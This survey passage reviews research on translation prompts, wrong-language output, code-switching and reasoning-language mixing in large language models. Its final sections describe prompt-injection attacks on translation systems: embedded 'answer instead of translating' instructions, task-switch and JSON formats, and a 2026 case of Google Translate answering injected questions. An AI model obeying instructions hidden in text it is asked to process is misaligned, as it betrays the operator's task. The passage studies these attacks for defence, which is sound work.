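### Spelling errors in the prompt

By 2025, researchers were mostly testing instruction-tuned models. Schmidtová and colleagues studied whether these models still needed carefully written prompts. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 text segments for each of three language pairs: Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese.

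Researchers took four prompts from a translation competition and added errors to the instructions, leaving the source text and the names of the languages intact. Some errors imitated common misspellings, as in "Tranzlate dhiss from". Others imitated spelling by ear, the simple phrasing of a language learner, or the clipped style of someone in a hurry. As a control, they also replaced, dropped or swapped characters at random.

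Heavy errors in the prompt reduced the share of output in the target language for every model and language pair. Spelling errors did the most damage. Schmidtová and colleagues compared the types of error by correlating translation quality with the prompt's similarity to its original version. The correlation was 0.77 for random character errors, 0.75 for phonetic spelling and 0.49 for common misspellings, but only 0.18 for a learner's phrasing. Simpler wording improved the translations for one of the prompts. Plain or slightly unidiomatic English should therefore do little harm if it is spelled correctly.

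Some of the lost output may not have been a translation at all. When random errors made the instructions unreadable, Llama sometimes treated them as a cipher and replied in English with an attempt to decode them. Other replies asked for clarification. If the user had requested Chinese, language identification would count an English reply like these as off target, even though the model had not tried to translate. In many cases, though, the models still translated correctly from a prompt that no person could read, apparently because the names of the two languages and the source text were enough.

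The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors. Short prompts were the most robust, and common misspellings had no measurable effect on a short prompt made up of a brief request and two language labels. The bare "German: (text) English:" pattern, which had worked best for GLM-130B, gave reasonable translations but was no longer the best. This is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions.

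No prompt was best for every model. A plain request to translate the following text worked best for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5, but it made Gemini produce more off-target translations. A prompt divided by headings suited GPT-4o-mini, but the other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers. A developer who changes models without retesting the prompt could therefore introduce wrong-language output, even if the new model is better overall.

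### Language coverage, template or model?

A model may translate into the wrong language because it has learned too little of the target language or because it handles the prompt incorrectly. Xu and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 include an example of each. For Russian, a different prompt raised the BLEU score from 0.6 to almost 23, so the model had already learned enough Russian. For Icelandic, no change they made to the prompt raised the score much above 3. After they trained the model on more text in Icelandic and the other languages, and then on a small set of good translations, the score reached 26.7. The web collection they used had 78 billion words of Russian and only 0.3 billion of Icelandic, so the original model had probably been trained on very little Icelandic.

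Schmidtová and colleagues also show that the languages a model supports affect whether it answers in the requested one. TowerInstruct, a model built for translation, often produced the wrong language when asked to translate Czech into Ukrainian, even with an error-free prompt. Neither is on its list of supported languages.

A larger model can fail where a smaller one from the same family copes. With an English template and no examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored 16.0 for Russian, while the 13B version scored 0.6. This is not a clean comparison, because Xu and colleagues did not use the same settings for both sizes throughout, and the two models may have used different methods of choosing tokens.

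The most extreme failure in recent work, by the translation model LLaMAX, is harder to explain. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (Liu, Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) examines how eight translation systems handle idioms and similar English phrases, such as "spill the beans" and "take a walk". The researchers translated nearly 4,000 sentences into seven languages and used language identification to discard output in the wrong language, including English sentences that a model had repeated. LLaMAX, which is based on Llama 3, failed on 99.89 percent of the sentences for Turkish and 99.80 percent for Japanese.

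Poor language coverage is an unlikely cause. In *LLaMAX*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) created the model by training Llama further on more than 64 billion tokens in 102 languages, including Turkish and Japanese. An earlier version translated about as well as a specialised system on a standard test. In the translation data, only a space separated each sentence from its translation. This may have taught the model to translate without teaching it to pay attention to language names, although the version in the idiom study had also been instruction-tuned.

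A template that was unsuitable for every language wouldn't explain the result either, because LLaMAX failed on only 16 percent of the sentences for German, 14 percent for Czech and less than 10 percent for Spanish, Russian and Chinese. If the same template worked for those languages, something specific to Turkish and Japanese must have gone wrong. It could have been a weakness in the model or a mistake in how the test software specified the two languages. Liu and colleagues give the prompt they used for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 but not the one for LLaMAX, so the cause can't be determined from their paper. The figure of over 99 percent comes from one model in one set-up and is not a general failure rate for Turkish.

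The study also tested GemmaX2, a translation model based on Google's Gemma 2. It failed on about 75 percent of sentences for Turkish and Czech, 79 percent for Japanese and 53 percent for Spanish. In one case it gave an accurate translation in French when the request was for Turkish. Opus, a conventional translation system that takes no written instructions, failed on 63 percent of the Turkish sentences. Its name contains the code for the whole Turkic family, so some of its output may have been in a related language. Google Translate failed on less than 10 percent of sentences for each of the seven languages.

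Liu and colleagues were studying idioms, so they excluded these failures from their quality scores. GemmaX2's remaining translations had the best average of all eight systems on one of the two measures. Liu and colleagues warn that this score is not directly comparable with those of systems that failed less often. A system that gets the language wrong three times out of four would be a poor choice for a user who wanted Turkish, however good its remaining translations are.

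Repeating the LLaMAX test with a Turkish template, or with one worked example, would help identify the cause. If the model then wrote Turkish, as LLaMA-2 wrote Russian, the original prompt caused the problem. If it still returned English, the next step would be to check the test software and then the model.

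## When do chat models answer in the wrong language?

A chat model has to choose a language for every reply, usually without being told which one. In 2024, how well it did this depended mostly on the model. Marchisio and colleagues tested twelve instruction-tuned models on their Language Confusion Benchmark. When the prompt and the expected answer were in the same language, the share of responses with every line in the right language, called the line-level pass rate (LPR), ranged from 46 to 99 percent.

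### The 2024 baseline

The table gives the LPR of ten of the models. The cross-lingual columns cover English prompts that ask for an answer in another language, including users' requests to ChatGPT (ShareGPT) and the complex prompts written for the benchmark.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual, all prompts | Cross-lingual, ShareGPT | Cross-lingual, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 25.7 |
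| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 39.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 89.7 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 97.6 | 82.1 |

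Llama 3 scored poorly because it tended to reply in English. None of its responses to 100 Korean prompts passed, while 98 percent of its responses to Spanish prompts did. Mistral Large's results also varied by language, with 100 percent passing in French, 29 percent in Vietnamese and 19 percent in Hindi. Llama 3.1 scored 99 percent with the same number of parameters as Llama 3. Size therefore cannot explain the difference, and Meta must have changed something in the training.

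The best models of 2024 almost always answered in the user's language. They were less reliable when an English prompt asked for another language. Llama 3.1 passed every Korean prompt but only 52 percent of the English prompts that requested Korean. It could evidently write Korean, but it often didn't follow the instruction to use it.

Stray words were rarer than whole lines in the wrong language. For every model except Mixtral, in the six languages with non-Latin scripts, at least 93 percent of the monolingual responses with every line in the right language were also free of English words. About a quarter of Mixtral's responses that met the same condition contained an English word.

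### Complex prompts, length and position

Every model did worse on the complex prompts than on the other cross-lingual ones. One complex prompt contains a text and instructions to extract the statistical techniques it mentions, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words. The instruction "Reply in Turkish" comes at the end.

The complex prompts are much longer than the ShareGPT ones, so length is an obvious possible cause. To test this, Marchisio and colleagues divided the complex prompts into three equal-sized groups by length.

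| Model | 21 to 65 words | 68 to 224 words | 227 to 2,971 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Command R+ | 82.1 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Command R | 42.7 | 28.1 | 38.0 |

The researchers found no clear pattern by prompt length and concluded that complexity causes the confusion. The results for the two Command models support this, since the longest prompts were easier than the medium ones. GPT-4's results are less clear, because its pass rate fell by 16 points after the shortest group and stayed low. The shortest complex prompts provide better evidence that length is not the cause. Command R passed on 43 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the ShareGPT prompts, and a few dozen extra words could hardly explain that gap. It is still uncertain what makes a prompt complex, because the researchers did not vary the number of tasks and the amount of supplied text separately.

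Command R's pass rate was 87 percent with a separate language instruction at the start and 85 percent with one at the end, but 69 percent when the request itself named the language, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Naming the language in the request lowered the pass rate by only 4 to 5 points for Command R+ and 1 to 3 points for GPT-4. A separate instruction was therefore the safer choice in 2024, especially with a weaker model, and its position made little difference.

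Marchisio and colleagues list several common situations that their benchmark leaves out: multi-turn conversations, prompts that mix languages, and source material in a language other than the user's. Later studies of these situations found failures even in models that would do very well on the original benchmark.

### Users who switch language mid-conversation

In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) examined what happens when a user changes language partway through a conversation. They translated 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then combined the versions so that only the user's last message was in a different language. In one example, the user asks in English about sociological issues, requesting at most four words per theory, and then continues in Spanish.

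The table shows how often each model replied in the language of the last message, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

When a user switched from English to another language, all five models usually replied in that language. When the user switched to English, GPT-5 nearly always replied in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ almost always continued in the earlier language. Kim and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour query-following and the other two models' behaviour context-anchoring.

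The second label fits only half of the results. A model that always kept to the conversation's language would have scored close to zero in both columns, but Claude Opus 4.5 switched away from English 96 percent of the time. It behaved as if any other language in the conversation took priority over English. Switches between two foreign languages were less predictable. Claude followed 81 percent of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19 percent of those from Arabic to Spanish, while GPT-5 followed at least 96 percent in all four directions tested.

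Some models were less likely to switch to English when the user did if the conversation had been long. Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to 82 percent of English messages after a short foreign-language conversation, but to 61 percent when the conversation had 11 or more turns. GPT-5 showed no significant change.

Kim and colleagues also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, that told the model always to respond in the language of the user's most recent message. It changed the results for switches to English by less than 1.5 points in all three models they tested. This is surprising for Command R+, because Marchisio and colleagues found that the same August 2024 version produced the requested language 95 percent of the time. The difference may be that Marchisio and colleagues' prompts named the language, while this system prompt left the model to work it out from the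 last message. Kim and colleagues did not test a system prompt that named a language.

The content of the replies suffered little. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50 percent of the tasks correctly after a switch to English and 49 percent when the whole conversation was in the foreign language. The models clearly understood the last message, whichever language they answered in.

One weakness of the test is that the models received a finished transcript, which Google Translate had produced and GPT-4o-mini had corrected, instead of writing the earlier replies themselves. The results might differ in a live conversation, where the model would have determined the language of its replies from the start.

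### Prompts that mix two languages

Bilingual users also mix languages within a single message. In *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, Oh, Yoo and Oh found that leading models often chose the wrong language when replying to prompts that mixed Korean and English. With a fourth colleague, they then developed OLA, a larger benchmark with more detailed results. They found that users specified the reply language in only 45 of 335 logged conversations that mixed the two languages, and many of those 45 were translation requests.

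The simpler part of OLA consists of questions in English or Korean with a few nouns in the other language. One question, about why to do a warm-up set before the main exercise, is in English except for the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise". Annotators expected an answer in English. Oh and colleagues later made similar prompts for Chinese and Indonesian but did not have annotators confirm the expected language. The table shows how often two models answered in the expected language.

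| Language mixed with English | GPT-5.1, English expected | GPT-5.1, other language expected | Gemini 3 Pro, English expected | Gemini 3 Pro, other language expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 21.5 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 8.8 | 99.3 | 36.5 | 99.3 |
| Indonesian | 16.9 | 97.4 | 41.6 | 99.5 |

Llama 3 had answered in English when it should have used another language, but these newer models did the opposite. A few Korean nouns in an English question were usually enough to produce a Korean answer. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble returning to English after a conversation in another language. An unfamiliar script cannot be the whole reason, because the problem also occurred with Indonesian, which uses the same letters as English. Qwen 2.5, an older open model, did better than the newest models, answering in English for 72 percent of the English questions that contained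 Korean nouns.

All the models scored nearly 100 percent once the prompt named the language, so their difficulty was in working out what the user expected, not in writing English. Oh and colleagues confirmed this by asking models to choose a language before answering. On average, more than 92 percent of the answers were in the chosen language, so most of the errors came from the choice itself.

The choice of answer language seems to depend on superficial features of the prompt. The more Korean letters an English question contained, the more likely the answer was to be in Korean. The language of the last word, which is Korean in the warm-up question, also had a strong effect, whatever the word's role in the sentence. The language of the first word had no effect.

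Oh and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain few prompts that mix English with another language and have English answers. If the data reflect real use, replying in the non-English language suits most people who mix languages, but not those who write mainly in English with some foreign words, such as a language learner or an English speaker living in Seoul.

The harder part of OLA puts the instruction in one language and the text it refers to in the other. The five models answered in the expected language in 58 to 68 percent of these cases. They again did worse when the user would have expected English, for example when a Korean instruction asked for a revision of an English draft. Whether the instruction came before or after the text usually made no difference when Korean was expected.

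Some replies changed language partway through. When asked an English question about recent advances in artificial intelligence that contained three Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 wrote its first sentence in English and then continued in Korean. Other replies contained a language unrelated to the prompt. Of the answers to Korean questions with English nouns, about 5 percent had a sentence in a third language and about 3 percent had stray characters from one. The open model OLMo 3.1 wrote the Korean word for "colonialism" partly in Russian letters.

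Neither of these two studies covers a model released in 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models. The newest commercial models they test, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from November 2025, and OLMo 3.1 dates from December. Llama's monolingual pass rate rose from 46 to 99 percent between two versions, so a developer can fix a problem like this quickly.

### When the right language is disputed

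Kim and colleagues scored replies by whether they matched the language of the last message, but they regard the two policies as design choices and do not call either one wrong. A user who switches to English on purpose will be annoyed by another reply in Spanish, while one who pastes an English question into a Spanish conversation may want the answer in Spanish. The model receives the same text in both cases. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that bilingual users preferred chatbots that matched their choice of language over several turns, which supports GPT-5's policy. Kim and colleagues still think that developers should be able to set the policy for each product, and that researchers should ask users what they prefer.

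Mixed prompts raise the same difficulty. In a pilot for OLA, annotators often disagreed about requests such as "Write an essay about...", because their expectations depended on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. The team rewrote these requests as questions and kept only prompts for which at least two annotators agreed on the expected language. This left 258 prompts with an English frame and 279 with a Korean one, from an initial set of 299. The low scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore come from fairly clear cases.

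### Source documents in another language

Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt. Someone who asks a question in Czech may therefore unknowingly give the model a prompt that is mostly English or German. The passages could influence the language of the answer as the Korean texts did in OLA.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar summarisation task, part of a wider test of chat models in 30 languages at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. The model received several reviews of a product or restaurant, in various languages, and had to summarise them in one of 14 target languages. One prompt was a request in German to summarise six Amazon reviews, including reviews in Swedish and English. In 86 percent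 of the 4,900 examples, none of the reviews was in the target language.

Kocmi and colleagues excluded three models from the human evaluation because the models' failures were obvious. Two versions of EuroLLM, a model for European languages, frequently copied the reviews in their original languages, and Cohere's Command R7B wrote Polish when asked for Czech. The other 17 models' summaries were weakest in naturalness. Some models used a language or dialect other than the one requested, and others left quotations from the reviews untranslated.

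The models differed most on Egyptian Arabic. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 averaged at least 5 out of 7 for it, although most models reached that score for German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Chinese. In the separate translation task, models asked for Egyptian Arabic mostly produced Modern Standard Arabic.

These results show that foreign-language source text still caused errors in 2025, but Kocmi and colleagues do not report how often models answered in the wrong language. Reviews are short and informal, and the prompts always stated the target language. A system that inserts long technical documents and leaves the model to infer the language might do worse. The 2026 edition again includes same-language and cross-lingual tasks, but only for systems with fewer than 10 billion parameters (WMT, 2026), so it cannot show how the largest chat models behave.

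### Reasoning in a different language from the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps may be in a different language from the question. In an example from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a user asks in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that it needs multiples of 60, checks them in Chinese, and returns to English to conclude that there is only one. The final answer is in English, so a user who read only the answer would not notice the switch.

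Reasoning models commonly reason in one language and answer in another. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that two of the larger open reasoning models they examined, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the prompt. The answer was usually in the user's language, and it differed from the language of the reasoning in more than 90 percent of the cases analysed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, which usually rewards only the final answer and leaves the language of the reasoning open.

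Wang and colleagues measured language mixing by labelling the language of each line of the reasoning and calculating the entropy of the language shares, which is zero when only one language appears. Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with the difficulty of the problem. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Part of this increase may come from the measurement, since advanced mathematics has more lines of symbols, which language identification cannot label reliably. But entropy also mostly rose with the difficulty of logic puzzles, which consist largely of ordinary sentences.

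Researchers disagree about whether this mixing does harm. The simplest test is to force a model to reason in one language and see whether its accuracy changes. Tam and colleagues did this by writing the first word or phrase of the reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and letting the model continue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 mathematics problems, averaged over four models and for QwQ-32B alone.

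| Language of the problem | Average, English reasoning | Average, same-language reasoning | QwQ-32B, English reasoning | QwQ-32B, same-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| Russian | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| Japanese | 84.9 | 66.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 65.2 |
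| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 | 67.8 | 55.6 |

Reasoning in the user's language instead of English lowered QwQ-32B's score by at most 3 points in the five languages with plenty of training data, and Spanish scored slightly higher than English. The score fell by 19 points in Telugu and 12 in Swahili. The smallest of the four models, with 8 billion parameters, lost 27 points on average across all seven languages. The drop therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles the language, which a single average would not show.

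Even when the models reasoned in English, however, they scored lowest on Swahili problems. This may be partly because Tam and colleagues translated the problems with Google Translate, which could have introduced errors. Mistranslation by the models may also contribute. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English than in the language of the question, but sometimes mistranslated the question into English, causing errors that reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided.

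*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the content of reasoning from its language. The researchers gave a model reasoning it had written in Swahili or Telugu to use on the same problems in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher if they translated the reasoning into English first. Models thus seem to make better use of English text even when the meaning is the same, although the translation may also have made some passages clearer.

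Wang and colleagues controlled the script of the reasoning instead of its language, by blocking every token from the scripts they had ruled out at each step. On the logic puzzles, restricting the models to Latin letters raised accuracy on Hindi prompts by 44 to 115 percent relative to unrestricted reasoning or to the native script, depending on the model. Latin or Chinese characters also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese prompts, and accuracy for all three languages was lowest in the native script. For English, French and Chinese prompts, accuracy was about the same in the native script as without restrictions, and lower in a foreign script.

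*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models solved significantly more mathematics problems when they could switch freely between English and Chinese than when they were restricted to one language. The restriction itself may explain part of the gap, because blocking a model's preferred token can disrupt its reasoning. The researchers therefore also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help. Allowing only those switches gave better results than reasoning in one language, which is stronger evidence that some switches are useful.

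The two findings are compatible if performance depends on access to the languages a model handles best. A model trained mainly on English and Chinese gains little from avoiding either one, while a Hindi prompt leads it to reason partly in a language it handles less well.

Beyond mathematics, Tam and colleagues found that working in the local language raised scores on questions about local customs by 1 point in southern Europe and 3 points in Oceania, with no consistent benefit elsewhere. They also tested harmful requests and concluded that reasoning outside English could make models safer, but their averages give this little support. In six of the seven languages, the rate of harmful answers differed by a point or less between reasoning in English and reasoning in that language. In Russian, the rate was 16 percent with Russian reasoning and 12 percent with English reasoning.

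Whether reasoning in another language counts as an error depends on whether the user needs to read the reasoning. A student who wants to follow a proof in Telugu cannot use steps written in English, but someone who needs only the result would get a less accurate answer if the model reasoned in Telugu. Asking for a particular language does not reliably solve the problem. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that even leading reasoning models struggled to reason in the language a user specified, and that prompts that made them comply more often substantially reduced their accuracy, especially on complex tasks.

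## What is a prompt trap, and which translation systems fall into it?

A prompt trap can occur whenever a source text contains words that could belong to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term for a model's unpredictable behaviour when its "input is mixed with prompt template phrases", and described the problem as specific to prompting. They illustrated it with the sentence about Dominic Raab but did not report how often it happens.

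People often translate texts that consist largely of instructions, such as recipes, exam papers and software manuals. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to identify the model that wrote a text, used GPT-4o-mini to translate its English test prompts into Persian and Chinese. Some of these prompts were requests for code, diagrams or images. A model that followed a request for code would return a program instead of a Persian request for one, so the researchers designed the procedure to translate these requests without carrying them out.

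### One stream of text for instructions and data

In the template that produced the Raab error, only the two language labels separate the source text from the rest of the prompt. When the prompt includes worked examples, the same labels mark each pair of sentences and then the new text. If the new text contains a language name and a colon, the prompt looks just like one with an extra example, even to a person reading the whole string.

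Chat models can still mistake source text for instructions when the two are in separate messages, because instruction tuning teaches them to treat the user's message as a request. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of how to adapt translations to their audience, puts the instruction to translate in the system prompt and only the source text in the user's message. In a second version, the user's message also contains an instruction about tone, so the model has to follow one part of the message and translate the other, with only two labels to separate them.

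Inside the model, the separation between messages is weaker than it looks on the screen:

1. The software inserts the source text into the template and converts everything into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins.
2. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. A word such as "answer" gets the same vector whether it comes from the operator's instruction or from the source text.
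3. Each layer of the model updates the vector at every position, using information from the positions before it. An instruction in the source text can therefore affect the choice of the next token in the same way as the operator's instruction.

The special tokens indicate where a piece of text came from, but the model has to learn from training how to use that information. The tokens alone don't force it to treat the source text only as text to translate.

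An operator can't avoid the problem by having the model skip instructions in the source text, because the model has to translate them. To translate "Close the window" into German, it must recognize the sentence as a command, identify the action, and determine whether the speaker is addressing a friend or a stranger. It would need most of the same information to obey the command.

A model can understand a request embedded in the source text without following it. To follow the request, it must be able to perform tasks other than translation, and a network trained only on pairs of sentences has learned only to translate. Sun and Miceli-Barone relied on this when they translated their test questions with mBART-50, a conventional translation network that had no tendency to answer questions. General-purpose language models can follow embedded requests because they can perform other tasks, the same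 ability that makes them attractive to developers.

### Larger models and English questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone took 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian and removed the bad translations. Each model received the questions in a clean form and in a manipulated form, which added an instruction in the source language to answer the question instead of translating it. They scored the outputs by question-mark accuracy, the share that ended in a question mark.

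The tests covered six model families in three pairs: T5 and FLAN-T5, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat. The second family in each pair is the instruction-tuned counterpart of the first. The models ranged from 61 million to 175 billion parameters, and all are now long out of date.

Larger models usually did better on clean questions but often did worse on manipulated ones, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated manipulated questions from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of the four model sizes and then dropped sharply. One plausible explanation is that a small model hardly reacts to the embedded instruction, while a larger one can follow it but can't recognise that it shouldn't.

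The other families were less consistent. Llama 2-chat did worst at its middle size, and T5 and FLAN-T5 had no clear trend. Without a worked example, larger Llama 2 models did worse in every translation direction. Only the decline for translation into English is good evidence of inverse scaling, because the models just repeated the questions when asked to translate out of English.

Size was not the only factor, since two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, resisted the manipulation better than earlier models of the same size. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on code, instruction tuning or both explains their better resistance.

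With one worked example in the prompt, Llama 2's question-mark accuracy on clean questions became nearly perfect, and its larger models were no longer consistently worse than the smaller ones on manipulated questions. But Llama 2-chat translated clean questions worse with an example than without one. Sun and Miceli-Barone think instruction tuning may have interfered with its ability to learn from examples. So a single example helps a base model but is not a general defence against prompt traps.

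The direction of translation also mattered. The table gives question-mark accuracy averaged over all the models tested.

| Direction | Clean questions | Manipulated questions |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.904 | 0.629 |
| English to German | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| French to English | 0.926 | 0.734 |
| English to French | 0.739 | 0.545 |

The models failed to translate more than a quarter of the English questions, even without any manipulation. Sun and Miceli-Barone attribute this to the models' mostly English training data. A model is more easily diverted from translating a question when the question is in the language that dominates its training data.

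The averages for German and French are not entirely comparable between directions, because the researchers tested T5 and FLAN-T5 only on translation out of English. For Russian they tested the same models in both directions, and the gap was just as large, with scores of 0.903 into English and 0.708 out of English. Poor command of the target language probably doesn't explain the gap either, since even a bad German translation of a question would normally end in a question mark. If anything, the scores for English sources are too high, because they include the English questions that Llama 2 repeated.

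### Five ways to manipulate the input

In their second study, Miceli-Barone and Sun tested the systems entered in the WMT 2024 translation competition, in all of its language pairs. They used clean questions and five manipulated formats.

The direct format closely resembles the one in the first study. In the "task switch" format, the text begins with a sentence and its translation, then makes a new request. This is meant to make the system apply the operator's instruction only to the first part and then treat the translation as finished. A variant adds a sample question with its answer. The last two formats present the same material in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange labelled values. If the operator's software also puts its input into JSON, the system might treat the attacker's labels as the operator's.

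In every case the correct output is a translation of the entire text, including the embedded instruction. Only the names of the JSON fields should stay in English.

Miceli-Barone and Sun divided the systems into four types. The first was nine general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, which each received four sample translations in the prompt. The second was translation-tuned systems, which were language models that competing teams had trained further on translations. The third was systems with other or unknown architectures, including conventional encoder-decoder networks. The fourth was four anonymous commercial online translators. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a version of GPT-4 classified as answers.

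| Format | General-purpose models | Translation-tuned models | Other architectures | Online translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Direct | 46 | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Task switch | 39 | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| Task switch with sample answer | 36 | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| JSON task switch | 13 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| JSON task switch with sample answer | 22 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

The JSON formats still harmed translation, despite their low rates. The judge classified only 67 percent of the general-purpose models' outputs as translations in the simpler JSON format, compared with 92 percent for clean questions. Many of the remaining outputs were neither translations nor answers.

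Models of the same type also varied widely around the average. In the direct format from English to Russian, the judge classified all of Claude 3's outputs as answers, along with 87 percent of Llama 3 70B's, 79 percent of GPT-4's, and only 11 percent of those from Aya 23, a multilingual model. The target language also mattered. From English to German, Claude 3 still answered 97 percent of the questions, but GPT-4 answered 20 percent and Llama 3 70B 14 percent. A developer who had tested GPT-4 only on German would have badly underestimated the risk for Russian.

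### How far to trust the judge

Miceli-Barone and Sun warn that their GPT-4 judge makes mistakes and that none of their measures can always distinguish a translation from an answer. They had no human evaluation to check the results against. Their detailed figures show that some of the judge's mistakes were very large.

The clearest case is the task-switch format with a sample answer. For English to Russian, one online translator's output scored 85 BLEU against the reference translation, so the two were nearly identical. The judge still classified 74 percent of these outputs as answers and none as translations. This is probably because the source text contains a question with its answer, so any faithful translation contains an answer too.

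The judge also failed on the simpler task-switch format. All of GPT-4's Russian outputs were closer to the reference translation than to the reference answers, but the judge labeled 38 percent of them answers and only 13 percent translations. The task-switch rates in the table are therefore probably much too high, and are a poor basis for ranking the four types of system.

The direct format has fewer of these problems, but the judge still seems to have classified too many outputs as answers. The same online translator ended 99.5 percent of its Russian outputs with a question mark, and 98.7 percent were closer to the reference translation than to the answers, yet the judge classified 19 percent as answers. Much of the 14 percent average for online translators may come from similar misclassifications.

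Other measures support the much higher figure for general-purpose models. In the direct format, only 62 percent of their outputs ended in a question mark, compared with 95 percent for translation-tuned models and 94 percent for online translators. About 100 percent of the other two groups' outputs were in the target language, but only 73 percent of the general-purpose models' outputs were. Presumably many of the general-purpose models answered in the language of the question, so their output was both off-target and a case of task drift.

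The results for other architectures are the hardest to interpret, because the group includes some systems that translate very poorly. CycleL, for example, scored below 2 BLEU on clean questions from English to Russian. The judge classified 18 percent of its outputs in the direct format as answers, but a system that could barely produce a Russian sentence is unlikely to have been answering questions.

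### Translation tuning as a defence

Although the judge is unreliable, the comparison suggests that training a language model for translation makes it less likely to obey its source text instead of translating it. Miceli-Barone and Sun argue that this training steers a model away from other tasks. They point out that the tuned models were generally smaller than the general-purpose models and translated clean questions about as well.

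This was not a controlled experiment. The teams used different base models and training data, and the researchers did not compare each tuned model with its own untuned version, so some of the difference could come from the base model. A smaller model may also be less able to answer questions, as the inverse scaling in the earlier study suggests.

Protection also varied between systems. In the direct format from English to Russian, the judge found answers in 6 percent of IKUN's outputs and 54 percent of IOL Research's. Judge error can't explain all of the second figure, because 35 percent of IOL Research's outputs were at least as close to the answers as to the reference translation. IOL Research had one of the highest BLEU scores for Russian on clean questions, so a system that translates well can still be vulnerable to the attack. Across all the systems, higher scores on clean questions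 tended to go with fewer successful attacks, but those scores explained only 14 percent of the variation.

The test used only single-line attacks, each in a single exchange, so it did not cover longer documents or attacks spread over several messages. The general-purpose models of 2024 are also out of date, and some may have improved more than the translation-tuned systems since then.

### Google Translate in February 2026

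Google began using its Gemini language models in Google Translate in December 2025. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, promised better translations of idioms and slang. The change began in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 other languages.

In February 2026 a Tumblr user posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. The input was a question in Chinese, followed by an instruction in English. Google Translate translated the question correctly but then answered it.

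An anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong repeated the tests on 7 February and reported the results in *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). The manipulation worked for questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French when the target language was English, but not for translations from English into other languages. Google Translate obeyed instructions in English but only translated those in French, German or Japanese. Changes to the wording or layout also made the manipulation fail, and the writer had no good explanation for this.

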